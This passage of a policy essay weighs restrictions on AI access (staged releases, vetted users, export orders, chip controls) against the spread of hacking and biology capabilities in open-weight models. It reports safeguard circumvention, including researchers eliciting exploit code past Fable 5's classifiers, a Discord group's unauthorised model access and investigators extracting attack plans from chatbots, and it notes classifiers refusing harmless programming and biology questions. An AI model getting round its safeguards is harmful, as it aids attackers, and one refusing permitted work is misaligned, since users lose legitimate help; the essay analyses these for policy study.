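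If so, removing documents about cyberattacks, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, will have a limited effect. The model may not learn particular tricks, but a good programmer can rediscover many of those or look them up. A stricter filter would also damage the model's abilities in related subjects. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, removing medical content slightly weakened the model's biology. Removing hacking content would somewhat weaken its programming, which is much of what customers pay for.

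Defenders also want models that can find security flaws. Axios reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs if their maintainers asked. The model would have to be able to find serious flaws to be useful for this, and the list it produced would help an attacker as much as a maintainer.

Dangerous biology depends more on specific facts that most users never need, such as how a particular virus behaves. But some of the work, such as figuring out why an experiment failed, takes general laboratory judgment, which no filter can remove without harming ordinary research. Anthropic found that distilled models could help with dangerous biology even when the copied exchanges contained little of it, which also suggests that general reasoning matters. Those models had probably learned their biology elsewhere, though, so the finding doesn't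 show that reasoning can replace missing facts.

Premise 5 therefore fails, at least in part, for dangerous biology that depends on specific knowledge, but it looks close to true for hacking. A developer can publish a useful model that knows little about dangerous viruses, and a beginner who downloads it will get less help from it until somebody with the right data restores the missing knowledge and shares the result. No comparable option exists for hacking, so a government that wants to keep strong hacking ability from the public would also have to withhold the weights of strong programming models, and the public would lose everything else those models could do.

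## What restrictions on access have achieved

According to the argument for inherent spread, no access control can contain a dangerous capability for long. Companies and governments have tried several kinds of control, and the results provide a test of that claim.

In a staged release, a developer publishes a model's weights in steps, usually starting with smaller versions, and looks for misuse before the next step. Structured access, a term from a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane, means offering a model only through a hosted service that limits what people can do with it. A stricter version admits only vetted users. An export control on a model requires a government licence before foreigners can obtain it or, in one recent case, even use it. Chip controls restrict access to the hardware that developers need to train and run models.

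The important facts about each of these restrictions are whom it kept out, how long it lasted, what ended it and what drawbacks it had.

### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version less than a tenth as large. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

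On 22 August, six months after OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 and before it released the model, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size that they had trained themselves. Anyone who wanted a model like GPT-2 could now use theirs. OpenAI had kept its training data private but had described how it chose the web pages, so the students collected a similar set. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

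Another student, Connor Leahy in Munich, announced in June that he had trained his own version of GPT-2 and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. His decision delayed a public release by about ten weeks, until Gokaslan and Cohen published their version. Bostrom and colleagues describe this pattern, in which the least cautious person decides for everyone.

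Nobody can say whether the six-month delay prevented any harm. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, even though the smaller versions were already public, so there may have been little to prevent. During the delay, OpenAI gave the full model to a few outside research groups, and a survey by researchers at Cornell found that readers rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next largest version. By then, withholding the full model was evidently preventing very little harm. It also caused only minor problems, mainly for other researchers, who had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the model could do.

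### Mythos Preview and its selected users

Claude Mythos Preview was a more serious case. Government testers found that its hacking skills were real, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's warnings about it "fear-based marketing". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, succeeding in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones and three of ten on a harder network that no model had beaten before.

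Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The company offered them up to $100 million of free use to look for flaws in their own systems. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, from more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

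*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord group got into the model on 7 April, the first day of the restriction. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from another company, Mercor. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did.

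The group apparently didn't use the model for attacks, but Bloomberg reported about two weeks later that the group still had access, and Anthropic said it was investigating. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in. That is a guess, but a company could reasonably plan for it. Either way, the intruders never had the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

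Within weeks, OpenAI matched much of what Mythos Preview could do. Its GPT-5.5, also from April, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter tests, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards. Anthropic's restriction therefore gave its partners use of this level of skill without safeguards, but never sole use of it.

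### Splitting one model in two

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had expanded access to such models from a handful of organisations to everyone.

Anthropic sold one underlying model under two names. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, while everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which runs with smaller programs called classifiers that check each exchange. When a classifier detects a request that might help an attacker, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable. Anthropic wrote at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

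Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for such a release. The difficulty, it said, was making them both strong and precise. Fable's safeguards were strong, but Anthropic gave up much of the precision. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who slightly tricks a classifier will usually still get nothing dangerous. As a result, a programmer with an innocent question about a security bug can get a weaker model's answer.

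Anthropic kept the split in later versions. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October, the company replaced the single list of partners with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

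The main drawback of vetting was that it left most defenders without access. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would need the most advanced tools, but by then it had admitted only about 200 organisations. Even if only 200,000 needed access, about one in a thousand had it. Those left out were mostly smaller organisations, and a small hospital or town council is less likely than JPMorganChase to have good security staff.

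### When the public got the weights

Open-weight models took longer to reach this level. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, caught up with Mythos 5. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported both models' results on three new simulated networks with better security than the old ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives some of the scores. On a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came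 close. Neither model could break into the most difficult network, though two newer OpenAI models had.

Differences of one attempt in ten are too small to show that Kimi is better. The networks also had nobody defending them. But K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. It matched Mythos 5 even though Moonshot had filtered material on cyberattacks out of the model's training data.

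Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 148 days after the launch of Mythos 5 and 211 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The public therefore waited between five and seven months for an unguarded model with these skills. AISI compared Kimi only with Mythos 5, but that is the later of the two Anthropic models, so seven months is probably an upper limit on the wait for a model matching Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models in six to twelve months, and the first one with public weights appeared after five.

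A rival, not the intruders on Discord, ended the restriction on unguarded access by building a comparable model and giving it away, as Gokaslan and Cohen had done with GPT-2.

### An order against foreigners that shut out everyone

The US government tried a different kind of barrier in June. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

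The order took effect at once and also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could have blocked users abroad by their internet addresses, but it couldn't tell citizenship from an address and had no reliable way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of people that evening, so it switched off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown about seven hours after the letter arrived.

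Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could write the same code as Fable. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but if the finding is right, the order kept both Americans and foreigners from using an ability that a Chinese company was already offering.

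The legal basis was also shaky. The department regularly uses such private letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to annul the order.

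The government backed down before a court could rule. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of companies and agencies at more than 100. For a few days, these organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable, while the public still couldn't use Fable. The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again on 1 July after 19 days offline.

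In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints from some users that Fable now refused basic biology questions. The company also promised to let the government test future models before release.

No evidence has appeared that the order stopped an attack. Its more lasting effect was on how American companies release models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI that same month to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first. OpenAI released them more widely in July. The episode also showed that a government can get a closed model withdrawn worldwide in a single evening, which no government could do to Kimi K3.1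 Pro.

### What GLM-5.2 could replace

The Chinese company Z.ai launched its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the launch the market's reply and say the timing was no coincidence. They also mention a Japanese company that advertised its new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

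Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, writes that on 13 June Z.ai released the model only to subscribers of its coding service. The company published the weights on 16 June, four days after the order, and SemiAnalysis gives the same date for the files on Hugging Face. Z.ai must have trained the 753-billion-weight model long before anyone knew about the order. At most, the company could have brought the launch forward in response and adjusted the advertising, which promised "no regional limits".

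GLM-5.2 was also a poor substitute for Fable. On a test of writing business documents, it scored 1,266 points, compared with 1,587 for Fable 5 and 1,356 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. If these points work like chess ratings, Fable's document would beat GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time, and Opus 4.8's would do so about 63% of the time. The order never covered Opus 4.8, so a foreign company that lost Fable on 12 June and wanted the best model for such work would have done best to stay with Anthropic and use Opus 4.8.

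GLM-5.2 was cheaper, and nobody in Washington could turn it off. A bank in Singapore may accept somewhat worse documents in return, particularly after seeing how quickly Fable disappeared. It is not known how many customers made this choice. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and for roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and it was probably due more to price than to fear of losing access.

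They also argue that the order locked most engineers at American laboratories out of their employers' best models, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the problem, since many foreign-born engineers are American citizens. But locking out even a quarter of the people responsible for a model's safeguards makes it harder to fix the fault that prompted the order.

### Chips and rented computing

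Since October 2022, the United States has required licences for selling the most advanced AI chips to China. These controls are meant to slow the companies that build models. They don't affect what someone in China, or anywhere else, can do with a finished model that runs on chips already installed.

Efficient training is the best known of several ways Chinese companies have coped with the restrictions. After the first rules, Nvidia made the H800, a version of its leading chip with slower connections between chips, which it could sell to China for about a year. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months of computing, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours, on better chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 matched or beat on most tests. DeepSeek's engineers had written software that kept the chips busy while data crossed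 the slow connections.

Efficiency doesn't make up for a shortage of chips, however, because a company with ten times as many can use the same methods. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could adopt them.

Smuggling is another way round the controls. In 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That central figure would be enough for almost 70 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3.

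Chinese companies could also legally rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The US government moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Because the rule applies to the chips, which are clearly exports, it appears to avoid part of the legal difficulty that the June order faced.

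The best public evidence that restricting access to overseas computing could matter comes from Moonshot. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

A slower schedule would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose an open-weight model is *L* months behind when it comes out and the next one follows *T* months later. In between, the model's abilities get older by a month each month, so their average age is

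L + T/2

If *L* is five months, the time Moonshot took to match Mythos 5 at hacking, the average is eight months when *T* is six months and eleven when *T* is twelve. This assumes no other company publishes a better model in the meantime. DeepSeek or Alibaba might, unless the rule slows them too.

China's alternative to American chips is Huawei. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. But China's chip shortage is partly Beijing's own choice. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that when Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, which is better than the available Chinese chips, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it in order to create demand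 for domestic ones. They take this as a sign that China is not in an all-out race, but Beijing could equally be preparing for Washington to block sales again.

Graylin and Rosenwasser consider the chip controls a failure because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed while the controls were in force. AISI's finding that open-weight models' lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and 2026 is consistent with this. But nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without the controls, which is the comparison needed to judge them. Distillation may also have hidden some of their effect. Moonshot's forecast and the DeepSeek founder's remark that China has only 5% as much compute as the United States suggest that the controls have delayed Chinese developers considerably.

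Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that restrictions on access can impose costs and delays but can no longer determine who leads in AI. For someone who wants to prevent misuse, though, delay is the goal, and it matters little which country leads.

Chip controls also work against this purpose, because a chip shortage is one reason Chinese developers publish their weights. The controls probably reduce the number of strong Chinese models but increase the share that are open to everyone. If Moonshot had owned as many chips as Anthropic, it might have finished K3.1 Pro sooner and kept it closed.

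### Users, weights and chips

| Restriction | Whom it kept out | For how long | What ended it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's full version | Almost everyone outside OpenAI | 6 months | Two students rebuilt it | Few researchers could study it |
| Mythos-level hacking without safeguards | Everyone except vetted users | 5 to 7 months | Moonshot published a similar model | Most defenders went without |
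| Order on Fable 5 | All users worldwide | 19 days | The government withdrew it | Lost service, and more harmless requests blocked |
| Chip controls | Chinese developers, partly | Since 2022 | Still in force | Pressure to publish weights and build rival chips |

Controls on weights came closest to achieving their own aim, which was to keep a model's files from being taken. As far as anyone knows, nobody stole GPT-2 or any version of Mythos while its developer was withholding it. But these controls protect only one company's files, and the public eventually got the capability from a model someone else built. The two delays were about equally long, although rebuilding GPT-2 took two students and $50,000, while matching Mythos took one of China's best-funded AI companies. The much higher cost of building a model in 2026 reduced the number of organisations that could end the restriction, but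 it did not lengthen the delay, because only one of them had to succeed.

Controls on users are the easiest kind to get wrong, but also the easiest to repair. The Discord group got in because a contractor had access and the model was in a predictable place, and Anthropic could fix both problems. The June order failed because it sorted people by citizenship, which the company couldn't check, and because it gave no notice. The exemption of 26 June, which named organisations, worked immediately. Better design would have avoided most of the harm from both failures, and neither shows that access control is impossible. Vetting keeps out ordinary criminals who could otherwise buy access, at least until a rival publishes the weights of a similar model. After that, vetting only limits who may use Anthropic's version.

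Weak design also explains some of the smuggling and why Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad for years. Governments can close these gaps with more inspectors and tighter rules, as the November rule tries to do. Huawei is a different problem, because no American rule can stop a Chinese company from making chips for Chinese customers. But rival chip suppliers appear far more slowly than rival model suppliers. Four years after the first controls, Huawei still can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, whereas Moonshot needed five months to match Mythos 5.

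A government that wants a delay of years therefore gains more by controlling chips than by controlling who may use an American model. But chip controls aren't enough on their own, because they restrict only developers, and only before a model is trained. Once Moonshot had trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, the shortage of chips no longer protected anyone from the model's hacking ability, and the only government that could have kept the weights from the public was China's.

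## What a delay is worth against misuse

The public waited five to seven months for a model with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos models. Whether that delay prevented any harm depends on what attackers would have done with earlier access and how much defenders fixed in the meantime.

### From a model to an attack

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the cult had limited expertise, and they fear that a similar group with AI could do far more damage. But such a group needs more than a model's advice. Its members must intend to kill people, have enough skill to follow the advice, and obtain the materials. Their victims' defences must also fail.

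A group that wants to start an epidemic has to succeed at several steps, and its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has a 2% chance of mastering the laboratory work, a 20% chance of getting the materials unnoticed and a 50% chance of overwhelming the health authorities. Its overall chance is then 0.2%. If a model raises the chance of mastering the laboratory work to 10%, the overall chance rises to 1%. If suppliers then screen orders well enough to cut the chance of getting the materials unnoticed to 4%, the overall chance falls back to 0.2%. A model might also help the group get past the screening, but a government can sometimes offset a more capable model without controlling the model itself.

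*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: a developer builds a capability, it reaches users, somebody uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Access controls work on the first two stages. The paper calls all measures at the later stages adaptation. They can make the harmful use harder, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage.

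Their example is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can hide its employees' contact details so the criminal can't contact them. It can train staff to recognise such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It can leave false documents on its servers so that whoever buys the stolen files can't trust them. For an attack on a power grid, the corresponding measures include detecting intruders better, sharing information between operators, and keeping spare equipment and a plan for rapid repairs.

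### What a release adds

A model that explains how to build a bomb adds little risk if a library book explains it just as well. In a 2024 paper on the societal impact of open models, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that anyone who claims a release is dangerous should estimate its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools.

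Under their test, an analyst first identifies the attacker and the attack, then assesses how large the risk already is and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst next estimates how much risk the release would add and how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the answer. When they applied the test to earlier studies, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

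The test exposes weak claims well, but it doesn't show what a developer should do when the evidence is missing. Waiting is the reversible choice, since the developer can still publish later. The test also gets easier to pass with every release.

### Which models attackers use

The most detailed evidence on how terrorists use AI comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Both of its main factions had used AI to get help with weapons, plan attacks, avoid detection and review missions afterwards. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, a former commander told her they had also used it to learn to jump trenches on motorcycles.

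According to DW, the former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) adds DeepSeek's chatbot. People normally use all five as hosted services. Other cases look similar. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that a group aligned with Al Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. DW also describes extremists who shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

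Known cases probably overstate how much misuse involves hosted models, because providers keep records and people running downloaded models may not. But Juelich's evidence also points to hosted services, and it comes from interviews rather than provider records. This makes sense for fighters with phones, since a chatbot app needs no special hardware or technical skill. Keeping weights secret would not have stopped any of these people, but better safeguards might have.

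Those safeguards are still weak. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Providers can fix this without withholding anything from customers who never ask for such plans. But fixing it will give terrorists more reason to switch to open-weight models, and the lag will then determine how good those substitutes are.

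None of this shows how many more people died because of AI. Boko Haram was building bombs long before chatbots existed. Juelich describes the group's use of AI as conventional so far, although some former members said it had once considered mass-casualty weapons. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the overall effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

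The evidence on biological weapons concerns the advice that models can give, not actual attacks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a December 2025 RAND study by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, which found that current models can guide users through technical steps needed to develop such weapons. It also cites a CNAS warning that models could help attackers work out why an experiment failed. The paper concludes that more conflict between smaller powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, but calls the estimate especially uncertain for biology.

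Beginners may fail at laboratory work even with good instructions, because it takes hands-on skill. The need for some of the same skill slowed countries that were copying the atomic bomb. The best test would give some beginners a model and others only a search engine, then compare what each group produced. Until such trials show a large difference, the main argument for caution is how many people a successful attack could kill.

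### Keeping the capability from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat the most dangerous AI capabilities somewhat like weapons of mass destruction. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, have inspectors check where the chips are, and have the chips' software report their location. AI companies would guard their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, filter harmful requests, and verify the identity of customers such as virologists who need unfiltered answers.

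They take this position because they think attackers have the advantage. A new virus can spread faster than researchers can develop a vaccine. Software in power stations and waterworks may go unrepaired for years, because the machines can't stop running or the company that wrote it no longer exists. They would let a technology spread freely where it mostly helps defenders, and restrict it where it helps attackers and the harm could be catastrophic. They want countries to agree not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

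They don't try to keep weights from China or other major powers. That level of security could take years to reach and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They also consider publishing weights more dangerous than having a rival superpower steal them, because terrorists are much more likely to use a biological weapon.

Toner objects that a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper, so controls have to cover more and more people. She writes that chip controls can limit how many companies build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight in a basement. She therefore considers indefinite nonproliferation ineffective and dangerous to freedom.

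That criticism applies less to a ban on publishing the weights of expert virologist models, because few developers can currently train one and most of them are in the United States and China. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese scholars, gives some reason to think the two countries could cooperate. Kyle Chan proposes an emergency hotline and common safety rules, which would keep attackers from switching to the less strict country's models. Qi Haotian of the Chinese delegation largely agrees, but opposes broad limits on the spread of AI because poorer countries need it for development.

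Hendrycks and colleagues also claim less for nonproliferation than Toner's objection suggests. They write that it is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

Their claim about attackers is harder to defend for hacking than for biology. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. For example, an attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose when to strike, while defenders design their own networks and can monitor them. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, with no single answer overall.

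### How much three more months are worth

Toner would use the lag between closed models and widely available ones to prepare for misuse. Governments could help power grid operators improve their security, and software companies could build the newest models into defensive tools. She suggests protecting against epidemics by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines that work against many strains.

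Suppose open-weight models reach a dangerous capability L months after closed ones, and defenders need R months to repair most of the systems at risk. If a restriction adds D months, then

months of exposure = R − L − D

or zero if the result is negative. With a lag of five months and nine months of repairs, attackers have the capability for four months before the repairs are finished. Three more months of restriction leave one month of exposure. A fourth would remove it, and any further delay would gain nothing.

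Better forecasting can have the same effect. If defenders recognise the danger three months before the closed model exists and start work at once, they cut the exposure from four months to one without further delaying anyone's access to the model.

Defenders repair many systems before they reach the last one, though. If they work at a steady pace, the average system is unprotected for (R − L − D)² / 2R months after attackers get the model. The table compares repairs that take nine months with repairs that take three years.

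| Time defenders need | Attackers get the model after | Exposure until the last repair | Average unprotected time per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 5 months | 4 months | 27 days |
| 9 months | 8 months | 1 month | 2 days |
| 3 years | 5 months | 31 months | 13 months |
| 3 years | 8 months | 28 months | 11 months |

The extra restriction removes nearly all the danger when repairs take nine months, but leaves most of it when they take three years, even though it prevents more unprotected time in the slower case. Preparing for pandemics is closer to the slower case, since developing vaccines and building factories to produce them can take years. A short restriction would still be worthwhile, but a government that wanted to avoid the danger would have to keep the weights private until the defences existed. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* similarly argues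 that publishing models that help people make biological weapons would cause many expected deaths because strong biological defences are not yet in place.

The calculation also assumes that a published model stays as dangerous as it was at release. Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. Z.ai did something similar when it turned GLM-5.2's base model into GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking. Someone with the GLM-5.2 weights, enough chips and the right skills might have made part of that improvement on their own.

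Suppose such a technique gives a public model the dangerous capability after two months instead of five. Exposure then lasts seven months, and restricting new releases for three more months does not shorten it, because attackers already have the model file. Defenders should therefore prepare for what people could build from today's public models as well as for the next release.

A longer buffer also doesn't help if nobody uses the time. A hospital that ignores a warning for five months may ignore it for eight. Toner concedes that the time could be too short or the repairs too difficult, particularly if several dangers arrive at once. But that is a reason to start earlier and pay for the repairs, and it applies equally to a restriction that some rival will eventually end.

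### Defences that don't depend on the model

Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that keeping dangerous AI from spreading would require extraordinary government powers. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before there is evidence of harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

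The June order against Fable 5 met all three conditions to some degree. The government acted through a private letter, because of what the model might do, and cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip controls a modest intervention, and they think testing before release could give defenders useful time.

They expect the demands to escalate. If chip controls don't stop the spread, governments would have to restrict open weights, then hosted services, and perhaps what researchers may publish or where they may work. Enforcing the nuclear rules has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although those rules can rely on controlling a physical material, uranium. Governments would also face the same demand again with the next powerful digital technology.

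Kapoor and Narayanan's example of a better approach is software that automatically finds flaws in other programs. For years, anyone has been able to download these tools, which search on a scale no person could match. They came to be used mainly for defense because a program's maintainers can examine it more thoroughly than outsiders can, and because the security industry paid for the tools' use. Kapoor and Narayanan now want similar help for schools, hospitals and small government agencies, including rewards for people who report flaws in their systems.

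The comparison is limited because those older tools mostly find places where a program may fail, while the newest models can also write a working attack. The earlier transition was painful too. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The comparison also fits epidemics poorly, because society can't recover from one that has killed millions the way it can from a broken website.

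Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can act on now. Screening DNA orders also works against attackers who don't use AI. Resilience relies on many defences, whereas a single discovery that made training much cheaper could end a restriction everywhere at once.

A bigger weakness, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit, is that governments have not done this work. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and utilities to cooperate for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is bad at that. Restricting a handful of companies is quicker, and more satisfying because it puts the burden on those who created the risk. If governments remain this slow, a temporary restriction is worth more, since defenders will have repaired less when it ends.

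Hendrycks and colleagues, Toner, and Kapoor and Narayanan all accept that a short delay can help, but they disagree about how far governments should go to prolong it.

### Mythos Preview and the PHP patches

Anthropic used its restriction on Mythos Preview much as Toner recommends, by letting defenders search for flaws first. After a flaw is found, somebody still has to confirm it, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get the owners of the affected machines to install it.

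Seven months is plenty of time to patch a browser like Chrome, which updates itself, but far too little to patch a power station that can't shut down. Because Anthropic gave access to so few organisations, the restriction probably helped large software companies and the customers who installed their fixes the most.

Governments were already planning for attackers with AI by the time the public had comparable weights. Lawfare reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organisations to prepare. Lawfare interprets this to mean that the alliance no longer believes anyone can limit these hacking capabilities to well-meaning users.

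In October, defenders had to react quickly to two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released urgent fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before sites were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget.

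Five days later, SC Media UK reported that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. That is encouraging, since GLM-5.3's weights had been public for almost two months and the model could turn published security fixes into working attacks. But five days is a short time, and a careful intruder might go unnoticed for much longer.

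The few days between the leak and the repairs were what mattered here, and no restriction on new models could have lengthened them. Fast repairs and temporary closures limited the danger. Access to strong models also helped, because researchers used them to find the flaws. Tighter limits on hacking questions might have delayed that discovery. An earlier restriction can still help, but only if defenders use the delay to find the flaws and plan how to repair them quickly.

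### Mistakes that could lead to a first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper, Juelich and colleagues, Belfer Center, October 2026) starts from the premise that such an attack has happened and examines which decisions contributed to it. It covers mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

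This approach treats the release of a model as one of several decisions that matter. A developer might not test what others could turn its model into. A website might distribute a version that no longer refuses anything, and a government might fail to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Preventing any one of these mistakes might be enough to stop an attack.

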